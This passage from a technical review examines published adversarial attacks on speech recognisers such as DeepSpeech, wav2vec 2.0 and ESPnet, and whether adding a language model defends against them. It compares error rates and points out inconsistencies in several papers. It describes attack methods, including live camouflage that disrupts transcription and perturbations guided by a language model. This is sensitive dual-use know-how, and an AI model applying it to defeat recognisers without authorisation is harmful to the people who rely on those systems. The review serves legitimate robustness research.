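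Carlini and Wagner's web page for the attack is less helpful because it tells readers who want to test the examples to install DeepSpeech and download the trained network, but leaves out the language model. In a 2018 thread on Mozilla's forum, *Different outputs when using DeepSpeech as python library*, the standard DeepSpeech command loads the n-gram model automatically, while a user's own Python program had run without it. Two readers who followed the web page could therefore have decoded the same file differently.

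The page also lists target sentences with spelling mistakes, such as "beocome" and "proeed". These mistakes may already have been in the Common Voice labels from which the targets were taken. If the recogniser did output them, that would suggest that no n-gram model was running, since it would have penalised both non-words heavily.

Carlini and Wagner probably decoded without the n-gram model, unlike the researchers who attacked Kaldi, a recogniser whose decoder includes a language model. If so, Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate shows what an attacker can do to the acoustic network, but not how many of the 1,000 targets DeepSpeech would still have transcribed with its usual decoding.

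### Misspellings and unreadable transcripts

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) shared Carlini and Wagner's view that errors like "test sentense" are of little use to an attacker. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, which describes their attack on Google's recogniser Lingvo, they wrote that untargeted examples "often only introduce spelling errors".

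If that were true of all untargeted attacks, a language model would be an excellent defence against them, but hardly anyone would need it because the errors would do little harm. For example, "Test sentense" has a word error rate (WER) of 50% because one of its two words is wrong. A language model can reduce this to zero, but a reader would have understood the sentence anyway. A large reduction in WER may therefore come mainly from correcting harmless errors.

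Untargeted attacks can do much more damage than this. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) addressed the "sentense" objection by counting an attack as successful only if the character error rate was above 50%, measured against the recogniser's transcript of the clean recording. "Test sentense" would not count, because its error rate is about 8%.

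Their attack was also harder in another respect. Instead of computing a new perturbation for each recording, they computed a single one, about nine seconds long, from 5,000 Common Voice recordings and added it to others it had not been computed for. On these, against Mozilla's DeepSpeech, it had the following effect:

| Mean distortion (dB) | Attacks above 50% CER (%) | Mean CER (%) |
|---|---|---|
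| −41.9 | 56.1 | 64 |
| −35.8 | 80.5 | 95 |
| −32.3 | 89.1 | 111 |

Nine out of ten transcripts had more than half their characters wrong when the perturbation was roughly as loud as Carlini and Wagner's first attack. Random noise with the same peak did far less damage. A CER of 50% is only a rough proxy for an unreadable transcript, since half a sentence can be enough to guess the subject. But with that many errors, a language model would often lack the correct neighbouring words it needs to repair them. Neekhara and colleagues do not say whether DeepSpeech's n-gram model was running, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much a language model would have recovered.

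Newer networks can make errors that contain no misspellings. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) reran this kind of attack on three recognisers that output word pieces and measured word error rates between 76% and 121%. They nevertheless repeat the argument that untargeted attacks can leave much of the original text or its meaning in place. In their example, "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said", six of the thirteen words survive the attack, including the last four. But the opening becomes "and but martha and his wife's rather planted with", which gives no clue to what the speaker liked. A lexicon would accept this opening because every word in it is English.

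The ending may have survived because the perturbation lasted only four seconds. Lu and colleagues also did not try to keep their perturbations quiet and do not report the loudness for this test, so the high error rates do not show how a faint perturbation would affect these networks.

An attacker can hide speech with a targeted attack that has silence as its target. Carlini and Wagner found this easier than producing a sentence. They could make DeepSpeech write nothing for any phrase at a distortion below −45 dB, which means the perturbation's peak is less than 1/170 of the speech's peak. For the best results they used a loss like their second one, which is satisfied once a blank or a space is the most probable symbol in every frame, so beam search might well bring some letters back. A language model might not help, since without a word bonus its bias towards short texts would favour an empty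 transcript.

### Later experiments on DeepSpeech

Later researchers repeated the attacks on other versions of DeepSpeech. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) examined whether the attacks by Carlini and Wagner and by Qin and colleagues still work when the audio is shifted in time.

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech 2 using 100 recordings of read English. They always decoded without an external language model, so they could not compare results with and without one. Their results confirm that the acoustic network alone is highly vulnerable. Under Qin and colleagues' targeted attack, the WER between the output and the attacker's sentences was only 5.1%. A simpler attack with seven gradient steps, which they used only to disrupt the transcript, raised the error rate from 10.9% to 97.5%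 at the middle of five perturbation sizes.

The same simple attack raised the error rate of a second recogniser, Espresso, only from 4.4% to 22.6%. Much of this apparent robustness came from label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident predictions. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained Espresso without it, its error rate under attack rose to 58.6%. Both versions predict each piece of text from the pieces before it, which gives them a stronger internal language model than a CTC network, so this feature of the architecture does not explain the difference between them.

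Markert and colleagues compared an English and a German version of DeepSpeech in 2022. The English n-gram model was built from 220 million sentences and the German one from 8 million. For each language they ran four experiments with 40 attacks each. The targets were about as long as the original in one experiment, longer in the second, shorter in the third, and the original with a negation added in the fourth. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed only once in each language, both times with a longer target. In English, it failed to turn "Poor Alice" into "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm".

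The German system was easier to attack. In all four experiments the attack needed significantly fewer steps to first succeed, and in three of them the perturbation was significantly quieter. When Markert and colleagues added Qin and colleagues' method for hiding the perturbation from human listeners, neither language was consistently more vulnerable.

The smaller German n-gram model may have given less protection, but the acoustic models differed as well. The English network was trained on about 1,000 hours of speech and the German one on about 162. The reported error rates on ordinary speech were 8.26% for English and 15.1% for German, so the German network may have had smaller acoustic margins for an attacker to overcome. Markert and colleagues also point out that German spelling follows the sound of a word more closely than English spelling does. They did not attack either system with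 its n-gram model switched off, which would be necessary to separate these causes.

It is unclear whether the n-gram models were used. Markert and colleagues used the public attack code for DeepSpeech 0.4.1, whose attack program has no option for a language-model file. They also call the whole recogniser a "language model", so their finding that the German "language model" is more prone to the attack is about the recogniser, not the n-gram model.

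## Neural Voice Camouflage, 2021: a direct test of the language model as a defence

In most of the experiments on DeepSpeech, it is unclear whether a language model was running. Chiquier and colleagues, however, explicitly added DeepSpeech's standard language model as a defence against their attack, Neural Voice Camouflage, and published the error rates with and without the model. The attack is untargeted and is meant to keep a hidden microphone and speech recogniser from transcribing people's conversations in a room.

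### Disrupting speech before the speaker says it

With a finished recording, an attacker can compute a perturbation that fits it exactly. In a live conversation this takes too long, because the speaker has moved on to other words by the time the perturbation is ready. Chiquier and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict a sound that will disrupt what comes next:

1. The network receives the last two seconds of speech as a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each frequency has at each moment.
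2. It outputs half a second of sound, with every sample limited to 0.8% of the speech's peak.
3. A loudspeaker plays this sound half a second later, on top of whatever the person is then saying.
4. The network repeats the prediction with newer speech.

The first 2.5 seconds of a conversation are therefore unprotected. One prediction takes 14 milliseconds. Many continuations are possible after any two seconds of speech, so the network learns to produce a single sound that disrupts as many of them as it can, instead of guessing the words.

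On Carlini and Wagner's scale, a limit of 0.8% is about −42 dB. The researchers compare the sound of the camouflage to a quiet air conditioner. People who transcribed the recordings made only 4% more errors with the camouflage than without it.

The researchers trained the attack network on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a dataset of people reading audiobooks. They kept DeepSpeech's parameters fixed and adjusted the attack network to increase DeepSpeech's loss on the correct transcripts. The language model was apparently not used in training. The training formula contains only the recogniser's network, and the researchers describe retraining the attack for two other defences but not for the language model. The camouflage is therefore a white-box attack on the acoustic model, but probably not an adaptive attack on the complete recogniser.

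In one of the paper's examples, the speaker says "i say you do know what this means and you must tell us". With the camouflage, the part after "know" becomes "wat this mean with la an you must hell uvssin with lo". Five words are wrong and four are extra, so the word error rate (WER) is 9/13, or 69%. A language model could probably restore "what" from "wat" and "and" from "an", but several of the other errors are real words.

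### Error rates with and without the language model

The researchers compared the camouflage with white noise and two gradient attacks. The offline gradient attack receives the whole recording in advance, which is impossible in a live conversation. The online version computes a perturbation for the speech it has just received and plays it over later speech. It needs more than three seconds of computation for two seconds of sound, so it could not keep up with a real speaker, but the researchers tested it as if there were no such delay. The table gives noise levels relative to the speech's peak, and all three attacks are limited to 0.8%.

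| Added sound | WER without language model (%) | WER with it (%) | CER without (%) | CER with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| White noise, 0.8% | 12.8 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| White noise, 5% | 28.4 | 17.9 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| White noise, 10% | 47.1 | 30.7 | 23.3 | 6.9 |
| Online gradient attack | 20.5 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Camouflage | 80.2 | 87.6 | 51.4 | 49.0 |
| Offline gradient attack | 100.9 | 100.5 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

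The language model raised the error rate on camouflaged speech, which is surprising for a defence. The paper's text shows that the published table does not have two columns swapped. Neural Voice Camouflage states that the camouflage worked better with the language model than without it, and gives the model's benefit on clean speech as 1.7 points, the difference between 11.3 and 9.6.

The language model removed more than a third of the word errors at the two louder levels of white noise, about a sixth of those from the online gradient attack, and almost none of those from the offline one. It added 7.4 errors per 100 words spoken under the camouflage. The researchers say in their abstract that the camouflage disrupts DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as the online gradient attack. That figure is for DeepSpeech without the language model, and it rises to 5.1 when the language model is used.

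The camouflage did much more damage than the noise, so these figures do not show that the language model fails because the sound is adversarial. At 80% WER, most words have damaged neighbours, and a language model would perform poorly whatever the cause. A better comparison would use noise loud enough to produce 80% WER, or a camouflage quiet enough to produce 47%. Chiquier and colleagues varied the loudness of the camouflage but did not report those results with a language model.

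The online gradient attack allows a rough comparison at lower error rates. Without the language model, its WER was 20.5%, about halfway between the 12.8% and 28.4% for the two quieter noise levels. With the language model, the attack's WER was 17.2%, compared with an estimated 14.6% for noise halfway between those levels. The language model therefore seems to have helped less against the attack than against equally damaging noise, but this comparison rests on one attack and a linear estimate between two noise levels.

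The camouflage also caused more errors within each wrong word than noise did. Assuming about five characters per word, including the space after it, the camouflage caused about 3.2 wrong characters per wrong word, compared with about 2.5 for the loudest noise. When more than half of a typical word is wrong, the correct spelling is rarely close enough for the search to find.

The camouflage produced a very different pattern of errors on wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser whose network first learns from recordings without transcripts. The researchers had not trained the attack on this network, so it was a transferred attack. It raised the WER from 3.8% to 28.0% but the character error rate (CER) only from 0.8% to 6.4%, or little more than one wrong character per wrong word. Such errors look like the misspellings that a language model corrects well. The defence might have helped most here, but the paper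 reports no result for wav2vec 2.0 with an added language model.

The table's CER values for white noise may contain a mistake, though its WER values show no such problem. With the language model running, faint white noise raises the WER from 9.6% to 11.3% but lowers the CER from 3.2% to 2.5%. A version of DeepSpeech trained to resist attacks shows the same pattern, with a CER of 6.7% on clean speech and 4.4% with faint noise. It is hard to see how noise could reduce character errors while causing more word errors.

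### How one wrong word becomes two

Chiquier and colleagues found from the transcripts that the language model had often split a non-word into two real words. The extra words increase the WER.

One of the paper's recordings contains the phrase "a shade of impatience". In an invented example of two errors, the attack makes the acoustic model favour "inpashuns" for the last word, and the language model changes this to "in patients".

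| Output | Word errors | WER | Character errors | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a shade of inpashuns | 1 substitution | 25% | 6 | 29% |
| a shade of in patients | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 50% | 4 | 19% |

The output has two words where the spoken phrase has one, so one counts as a substitution for "impatience" and the other as an insertion. This doubles the WER even though "in patients" is closer to the right spelling.

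A split does not always add an error. In the transcript quoted earlier, the attack turned "us" into "uvssin", which counts as one error. If the search replaced this with "of sin", the count would rise to two, but if it chose "us in", the count would stay at one, because "us" is correct and only the inserted "in" is wrong.

Splitting follows from how these decoders work. *Who Needs Words*, a paper on recognisers without a word list, explains that the decoder and language model usually restrict the vocabulary as well as scoring the words. The search then has to match a string like "inpashuns" to dictionary words. Few long words resemble any given string of nine letters, but many pairs of short words do, and the acoustic model only has to allow a space in the middle. By the margin condition, the decoder chooses the pair once its gain in language-model score exceeds its loss in acoustic score.

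The word bonus, b in the fused score, can make splits more frequent. In parlance's *ctcdecode*, a beam-search program for PyTorch, the language-model weight and the word bonus are separate settings that default to zero. Chiquier and colleagues do not say which decoder they used, and their description of the defence gives neither setting. Part of the rise to 87.6% could therefore come from a bonus that suited ordinary speech. Decoding the same recordings with b = 0 would show how much of the rise came from the bonus.

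If splitting explains the whole 7.4-point rise, it must have added at least seven words for every 100 spoken. The true number was probably higher, because the language model must also have corrected some words, which lowered the WER.

The published transcripts contain another kind of error that would be hard for a language model to remove. All three of the LibriSpeech examples include the word "with" at least twice where nobody said it. The attack network seems to have found a sound that DeepSpeech transcribes as "with". The word passes a lexicon check, and an n-gram model gives it a high probability in many contexts. The error also appears in recordings made in real rooms. In one, the speaker mentions something that "looks fantastic", and the transcript has "lookes fantasted with reasons with they".

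### A higher WER and a lower CER

For the camouflage, Chiquier and colleagues' table shows the CER falling from 51.4% to 49.0% while the WER rises, although they report similar trends in both rates. The trends are similar for clean speech and white noise, where both rates fall. The "in patients" example shows how the CER can fall while the WER rises. A split adds a whole word to the word count but only a space to the character count, and the letters on either side of the space may be closer to the correct transcript than before.

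The WER alone therefore does not show that the language model helped the speakers hide their conversation. An inserted word adds to the WER but removes nothing that the speaker said. A reader who said "a shade of in patients" aloud could guess the original about as easily as from "a shade of inpashuns".

The CER is also a flawed measure of harm, because it can improve when a transcript becomes more misleading. Replacing a non-word with "patients" improves the CER, but a reader who takes the word at face value may decide that the conversation was about a hospital. The non-word would have shown the reader that something had gone wrong, and might have preserved the sound of the original.

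However, both measures support the more modest conclusion that the language model gave almost no protection. About half of the characters were wrong with or without it, which is close to the threshold that Neekhara and colleagues set for a successful attack.

Separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions would show how much of the 87.6% comes from extra words. The number of informative words that survive matters most to an eavesdropper. Chiquier and colleagues compared how often DeepSpeech recognised individual words with and without the camouflage. Longer words were generally easier to disrupt, and "remembered" became almost unrecognisable. Repeating this analysis with the language model running would show whether it recovers any of these words or only short, common ones such as "the" and "and".

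### Denoising and adversarial training

The researchers tested two other defences against the same kind of attack. One was a denoiser, a network meant to remove everything except the speech from a recording before the recogniser processes it. The other was adversarial training, in which they trained DeepSpeech further on batches that were half clean recordings and half attacked ones.

| Defence | WER on clean speech (%) | WER with camouflage (%) | CER with camouflage (%) |
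|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 80.2 | 51.4 |
| Language model | 9.6 | 87.6 | 49.0 |
| Denoiser | 12.1 | 47.0 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial training | 18.7 | 52.5 | 29.0 |

The denoiser and adversarial training each roughly halved the CER, while the language model barely changed it. On clean speech, the denoiser made transcription only slightly worse, but adversarial training added 7.4 errors per 100 words. The language model was the only defence that improved transcription of clean speech.

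The denoiser was also given a harder test than the language model. Chiquier and colleagues retrained their attack network with the denoiser in place, so the 47.0% comes from an adaptive attack. The language model gave no protection even against an attack that apparently wasn't adapted to it. An attacker who did adapt to it could always fall back on the original camouflage, and so could achieve at least 87.6% in this set-up.

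It is less clear whether the attack on the adversarially trained recogniser was adaptive. The researchers first write that they retrained the attack network for it, but later describe the attack as strong "even without retraining". They also report improvements of 20.7 points of WER and 31.6 of CER in the text, but the differences in the table are 27.7 and 22.4. The 52.5% is therefore less certain than the figure for the denoiser.

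The paper says that both defences lowered the WER for all the attacks, but in the table the WER for the online gradient attack rises from 20.5% to 27.7% with the denoiser and to 22.5% with adversarial training. The denoiser worked best against the loudest white noise, reducing the WER from 47.1% to 12.2%, and the offline gradient attack, reducing it from 100.9% to 28.0%.

A denoiser changes the audio before the acoustic model scores it, so it can reduce the acoustic margin, whereas a language model can at most outweigh that margin afterwards. The two could also work together, since a transcript with half as many wrong characters gives the language model more intact words as context. The paper reports no results for the combination.

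### Semantic Gambit: a language model on the attacker's side

The camouflage network has to allow for many possible continuations because its only input is the sound of the last two seconds. A language model can narrow these down, since a place name is more likely than a verb after "the weather in". In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker this kind of information about likely next words.

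The Semantic Gambit attack takes one to four seconds of speech and transcribes it with the recogniser under attack. Llama 3 8B, an openly available large language model from Meta, then predicts the next words, up to 15 tokens (words or word fragments). A generator network takes the audio, the transcript and the predicted words, and produces a three-second perturbation. The researchers trained the generator to raise the CTC loss of wav2vec 2.0 on the correct transcripts. They set the perturbation's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to 20 dB over the three seconds it covers.

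The attack raised the WER on LibriSpeech from 2.05% to 35.63% after one second of listening, with no delay before the perturbation began. The errors come from only three seconds of each recording, but the WER is calculated over all the words. The median WER was 93.3% for recordings of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones.

The researchers also tested variants of the attack and several alternatives. The last two columns below are averages over the four lengths of speech that the attacker hears. Without an attack, the WER is about 2% throughout.

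| Attack | WER after 1 s of speech, no delay (%) | Average WER, no delay (%) | Average WER, 1 s delay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 35.6 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| Same generator, without text | 15.2 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| Reimplemented camouflage | 12.2 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| One fixed perturbation for all recordings | 17.4 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Actual next words instead of a forecast | 23.5 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
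| Offline gradient attack | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

The top two rows use the same generator, and with no delay, removing its text input lowers the average WER from 27.9% to 15.6%. But a live attacker cannot avoid the delay. The whole process took 663 milliseconds on average on a powerful graphics card, almost all of it for Llama's forecast. This fits within the one-second delay the researchers tested, but not the half-second one. With one second of delay, text adds less than three points of WER on average. A faster language model would bring the attack closer to the results without delay.

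The attack also probably doesn't work by predicting the right words. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming three seconds, the average WER without delay fell from 27.9% to 17.9%. If the advantage came from accurate knowledge of the next words, this variant should have been at least as strong. The researchers conclude that the forecast does not have to match what the person says.

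The version without text removes both the forecast and the transcript of what the attacker has already heard. No experiment removes only the forecast, so the contribution of Llama's predictions is unknown. Xie and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and at longer delays the ranking of their generator designs changed between settings. Some of the differences between attacks may therefore be due to chance in training.

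Xie and colleagues describe their attack as about three times as strong as the best earlier one for live speech (35.6% against 12.2%). This comparison also needs some care, because the 12.2% comes from their own reimplementation of the camouflage, trained on wav2vec 2.0 and limited to a three-second window. In the original experiments, the camouflage reached 28.0% on wav2vec 2.0 without being trained on it, but it covered everything after the first 2.5 seconds.

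Xie and colleagues include the offline gradient attack as an upper limit, but it is weaker than Semantic Gambit in every test without delay. An attacker with the whole recording could in principle find any perturbation that the generator finds, so the result suggests that 40 gradient steps were too few to reach the limit, not that a forecast is more useful than the complete recording.

### Whether the victim had a language model

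Xie and colleagues report no test in which wav2vec 2.0 used an external language model. They state that Llama only forecasts words for the attacker, and they leave the study of defenders who adapt to the attack for future work. The 35.63% therefore measures the acoustic network alone, as does the 80.2% for the camouflage.

The missing test would be easy to run, because PyTorch's *Speech Recognition Inference with CTC Beam Search Decoder* includes an example program that decodes wav2vec 2.0's output on LibriSpeech with a lexicon and a 4-gram language model trained on text from the same dataset.

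The outcome is hard to predict. The words before and after the three-second window remain intact, so a language model has more intact context than it does under the camouflage. But the window holds around 15 tokens, and a 4-gram model uses only the previous three words. It could help at the edges of the window, but in the middle it would rely on words that the attack may also have changed. The non-words could also split in two there, so the test should report insertions separately and include the CER.

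The attack's failure against Whisper provides some indirect evidence. Unlike wav2vec 2.0, Whisper is not a CTC network, and it has a stronger internal language model. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised Whisper's WER from about 4% to at most 4.9%, and in the median recording they caused no errors even within the attacked three seconds. The same perturbations raised the WER of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, from about 2% to as much as 19%.

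Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's internal language model can use the surrounding words to override the damaged sound. They also list other possible reasons: Whisper first converts the audio into a different representation, it learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and it processes the attacked audio together with the clean audio on both sides of the window. If a perturbation never disturbs Whisper's acoustic representation, the language model has nothing to correct. None of these attacks used Whisper's own gradients, and one that did would be a much harder test of the internal language model.

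## A recogniser for TED talks, 2020: the effect of a heavily weighted language model

In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) also published error rates with and without a language model. They attacked a recogniser for TED talks, and the language model again made the transcripts of attacked speech slightly worse. It also worsened the transcripts of speech with white noise loud enough to seriously impair recognition, a condition the camouflage experiment lacked.

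### The attention decoder

The recogniser comes from ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit. It contains a CTC network and an attention decoder, which share an encoder. The attention decoder writes the transcript one word piece at a time:

1. The encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, each covering a short stretch of sound.
2. The decoder assigns every vector a weight, according to how relevant that stretch seems for the next word piece.
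3. It adds up the weighted vectors, combines the sum with the word piece it has just written, and outputs a probability for each of 500 possible next pieces.
4. The search picks a piece, and the decoder repeats the process until it outputs an end-of-sentence symbol.

Each piece depends on the pieces before it, so an early mistake can cause later ones. The attention weights don't have to move through the recording from left to right, and the decoder sometimes skips part of a sentence or keeps repeating a phrase. *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning* (2016) addressed this by training the attention network together with a CTC network, which can only move forwards through the audio.

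Hori, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition*, used both networks in the beam search, along with a separate recurrent language model. A recurrent model reads a text piece by piece and updates an internal state, so it has no fixed window like that of an n-gram model. The search looks for the text with the highest value of

λ · log P_CTC(y|x) + (1 − λ) · log P_attention(y|x) + a · log P_LM(y)

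Kürzinger and colleagues set the language-model weight, a, to 1.0 in every test that used a language model. The weights of the two acoustic scores, λ and 1 − λ, add up to 1, so the language model has as much weight as both acoustic scores together.

### A one-step attack on the audio features

The network's input is a table of features rather than the sound wave itself. The table gives the energy in each frequency band at each moment, on a logarithmic scale. For every number in the table, the attack calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, then moves it by 0.3 in that direction. The attack is untargeted. It takes a single step, unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, which takes thousands of small ones.

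The loss comes from the attention decoder. Kürzinger and colleagues calculated gradients for overlapping groups of four word pieces and scaled them to the same size before adding them, so that no single part of the sentence would dominate. They had noticed that some attacks changed only a few words, while others disrupted the rest of the transcription.

Kürzinger (2024), in *Exploring Hybrid CTC/Attention End-to-End Speech Recognition*, gives an example of the second effect, using synthetic speech of the Peter Piper tongue-twister. An attack on the loss of only four word pieces left 14 of the 16 words wrong. The output begins "either piper cricker ticket tickless techners", which mixes real words with non-words and has hardly any intact context for a language model to use.

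The attack was not adaptive, because the researchers computed it without the language model. It also produces altered features rather than playable audio. Features leave out part of the original signal, so converting them back into audio is only approximate. Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, tested this conversion with the same kind of attack on a different dataset. The altered features raised the character error rate (CER) from 17.8% to 70.5%, and after conversion to audio it was still 62.2%. But in most of the recordings the perturbation had more energy than the speech, so it was audible. The TED experiment is probably weak evidence about quiet perturbations.

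An attack on the sound wave can do similar damage to an attention decoder. In experiments by Żelasko and colleagues, a one-step attack raised Espresso's word error rate (WER) from 4.4% to 65.3% at the middle of five perturbation sizes.

### Error rates with and without the language model

Kürzinger and colleagues tested a ready-made ESPnet model. Kürzinger's dissertation later added a newly trained model with a different encoder, which reads each recording forwards and backwards. The table gives the results for both models, with CTC and the attention decoder weighted equally. The decibel values are signal-to-noise ratios (SNR), so the noise is louder at 5 dB.

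| Model | Audio | WER without language model (%) | WER with it (%) | Reported CER without (%) | Reported CER with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | Clean | 18.6 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Ready-made | White noise, 30 dB | 21.3 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 19.2 |
| Ready-made | White noise, 5 dB | 68.3 | 72.7 | 66.1 | 73.2 |
| Ready-made | Attacked | 89.9 | 92.2 | 86.1 | 98.5 |
| Newly trained | Clean | 16.8 | 17.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
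| Newly trained | White noise, 30 dB | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Newly trained | White noise, 5 dB | 66.1 | 69.6 | 63.9 | 71.2 |
| Newly trained | Attacked | 60.8 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 65.9 |

With the ready-made model, the language model lowers the WER slightly when the damage is light but raises both error rates when it is heavy. With the newly trained model, it no longer helps under light damage and still does harm under heavy damage.

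The newly trained model allows a fairer comparison between noise and attack than the camouflage experiment did, because its error rates without a language model are similar under noise (66.1%) and attack (60.8%). Adding the language model raises the WER by 3.5 points under noise and 1.9 under attack, and the reported CER by 7.3 and 7.9 points. These results show no sign that adversarial errors are harder for a language model than equally severe errors from noise. On DeepSpeech, by contrast, Chiquier and colleagues found that a language model lowered the WER under white noise, but even their loudest noise left more than half of the words intact.

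Adding the CTC scores helped much more than adding the language model. With the attention decoder alone, the newly trained model had a WER of 67.7% on attacked audio and 76.0% under the louder noise. Adding CTC lowered these to 60.8% and 66.1%. The attack was computed from the attention decoder's loss, so it may have left intact some of the audio evidence that CTC uses.

The paper's CER figures are probably error rates for word pieces, the units the recogniser outputs, rather than for characters. In one example, the attack turns "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful" into "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". Five of the nine words are wrong, which matches the reported WER of 55.6%. The reported CER is 50.0%, but only 11 character edits are needed in a 50-character sentence, which gives 22%. The figures are therefore not comparable with the CER in the camouflage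 experiment.

If so, the language model added many wrong word pieces but few wrong words. This could happen if it replaced misspellings with unrelated words. A misspelling with one wrong piece out of three and an unrelated word with all three wrong each count as one wrong word. Such replacement differs from the splitting of non-words under the camouflage.

Skipped passages and loops could also raise the count, but Kürzinger and colleagues saw few of them. For the ready-made model under attack, they report about 90% substitutions and only 20% insertions or deletions. These figures add up to more than the WER in their table, so they are only a rough guide.

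### How much of the harm comes from the weight

Kürzinger and colleagues blame the higher error rates on the "relatively high weight" of 1.0. They kept it constant so that the results would be comparable, and did not tune it for any model.

This explanation is plausible. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* shows how much an unsuitable weight alone can increase errors. Its experiment used artificial speech data generated from the recogniser's own acoustic model, so the acoustic scores were exactly right. Changing only the language-model weight from 16, the system's usual setting, to 1 reduced the WER from 2.0% to 0.2%.

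However, a weight of 1.0 does not harm every recogniser of TED talks. Kürzinger also trained 70 recognisers on the same talks and tested them on unattacked speech with different language-model weights between 0 and 1. The best result, a WER of 17.6%, came from a combination of CTC and attention with a weight of 0.73. The effect was very different when he used only one of the two networks:

| Recogniser | WER without language model (%) | WER with it (%) | Language-model weight |
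|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | 36.9 | 22.6 | 1.00 |
| Attention decoder only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 0.41 |

A language model at full weight greatly improved the CTC recogniser, which does little to model likely wording. At less than half that weight, it ruined the attention decoder's transcripts of unattacked audio. Kürzinger suggests several causes. During training, the decoder always receives the correct previous piece, so it isn't trained for cases where the language model steers the search towards an unexpected one. Its attention weights are also slow to adjust to the new piece. Many of the recurrent language models he examined produced loops even without a recogniser, and the search had no limit on the length of its output. Lowering the weight might therefore not be enough to make a language model useful with an attention decoder, although combining the decoder with CTC seems to prevent the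 worst failures.

Decoding the same attacked recordings at many weights, from 0 to somewhat above 1, would separate the effect of the weight from that of the prior. The published results cover only weights of 0 and 1.0. If a weight of 0.3, for example, brought the newly trained model's WER on attacked audio below 60.8%, the prior would be useful and 1.0 would be too high. If every weight above zero increased the WER, the prior would be the problem. Running the same test with white noise at matching error rates would show whether attacks call for a different weight than noise does.

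Since a defender usually has to choose the weight before seeing the attack, the results should also include the error rate at the weight that works best on clean speech.

No published study seems to have varied the weight in this way on attacked or badly degraded speech, but there is some related evidence from difficult recordings. In *Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a 4-gram model lowered the WER of two recognisers by 9 and 11 points. The better recogniser reached 40.9%, so roughly half of its words had been wrong without the language model. A language model can therefore help even when the WER is high. But only about a fifth of the characters in those transcripts were wrong, so many of the wrong words were probably close to the right spelling.

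*Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* uses a language model to choose among finished candidates and reports results at several noise levels. With metro noise, this reranking lowered the WER from 3.9% to 3.5% at 15 dB but only from 9.9% to 9.8% at 0 dB. These error rates are far below those in the TED experiment, and the test did not vary the language model's weight.

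The effect of a heavy weight may also depend on the quality of the language model. *Multilingual and Fully Non-Autoregressive ASR with Large Language Model Fusion* (2024) found that the best weight rose from 0.25 for a model with 128 million parameters to 0.45 for one with 340 billion, and that larger models were less sensitive to the exact value. The language model for the TED talks was small, with two layers of 650 units each. A stronger one might allow a higher weight, but it would still have to recover the spoken words from damaged acoustic scores, not just find a more plausible sentence.

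### Adding a language model to adversarial training

Adversarial training could help a language model by reducing the acoustic margins it has to overcome. Kürzinger and colleagues trained two recognisers normally for five passes through the data. For another five passes, they added attacked versions of about one in twenty batches, with perturbations of random strength up to 0.3. Training for one recogniser used attacks on the attention decoder, and training for the other used attacks on both the decoder and CTC.

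The error rates on attacked audio were as follows:

| Model | WER without language model (%) | WER with it (%) | Reported CER without (%) | Reported CER with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 89.9 | 92.2 | 86.1 | 98.5 |
| Newly trained, no adversarial training | 60.8 | 62.7 | 58.0 | 65.9 |
| Adversarial training, attention attacks | 56.8 | 58.3 | 53.5 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial training, combined attacks | 58.6 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 61.8 |

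The language model raised both rates for every model. It raised the WER slightly less after adversarial training, but the two defences together were still worse than adversarial training alone. More than half of the words remained wrong, so the recogniser may never have been accurate enough for a language model to help. On clean speech, the language model changed the WER of the adversarially trained models by at most 0.1 points.

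The 2020 paper credits adversarial training with lowering the WER on attacked audio by 24 to 33 points. This is relative to the ready-made model, which had a different encoder and about four times as many parameters. Kürzinger later reported results for the newly trained model, which is a better control. Compared with that model, adversarial training lowered the WER by only 2.2 to 4.0 points without a language model and 2.8 to 4.4 with one. These differences come from one trained model of each kind, so chance in training may account for some of them.

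Most of the apparent robustness therefore came with the change of model. The reason is unclear because neither publication specifies whether the researchers computed new perturbations for each recogniser. If they reused those from the ready-made model, the other three were tested only against a transferred attack, and perturbations computed on their own gradients could do more damage.

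## Kaldi, 2018–2019: attacks on a system whose decoder includes a language model

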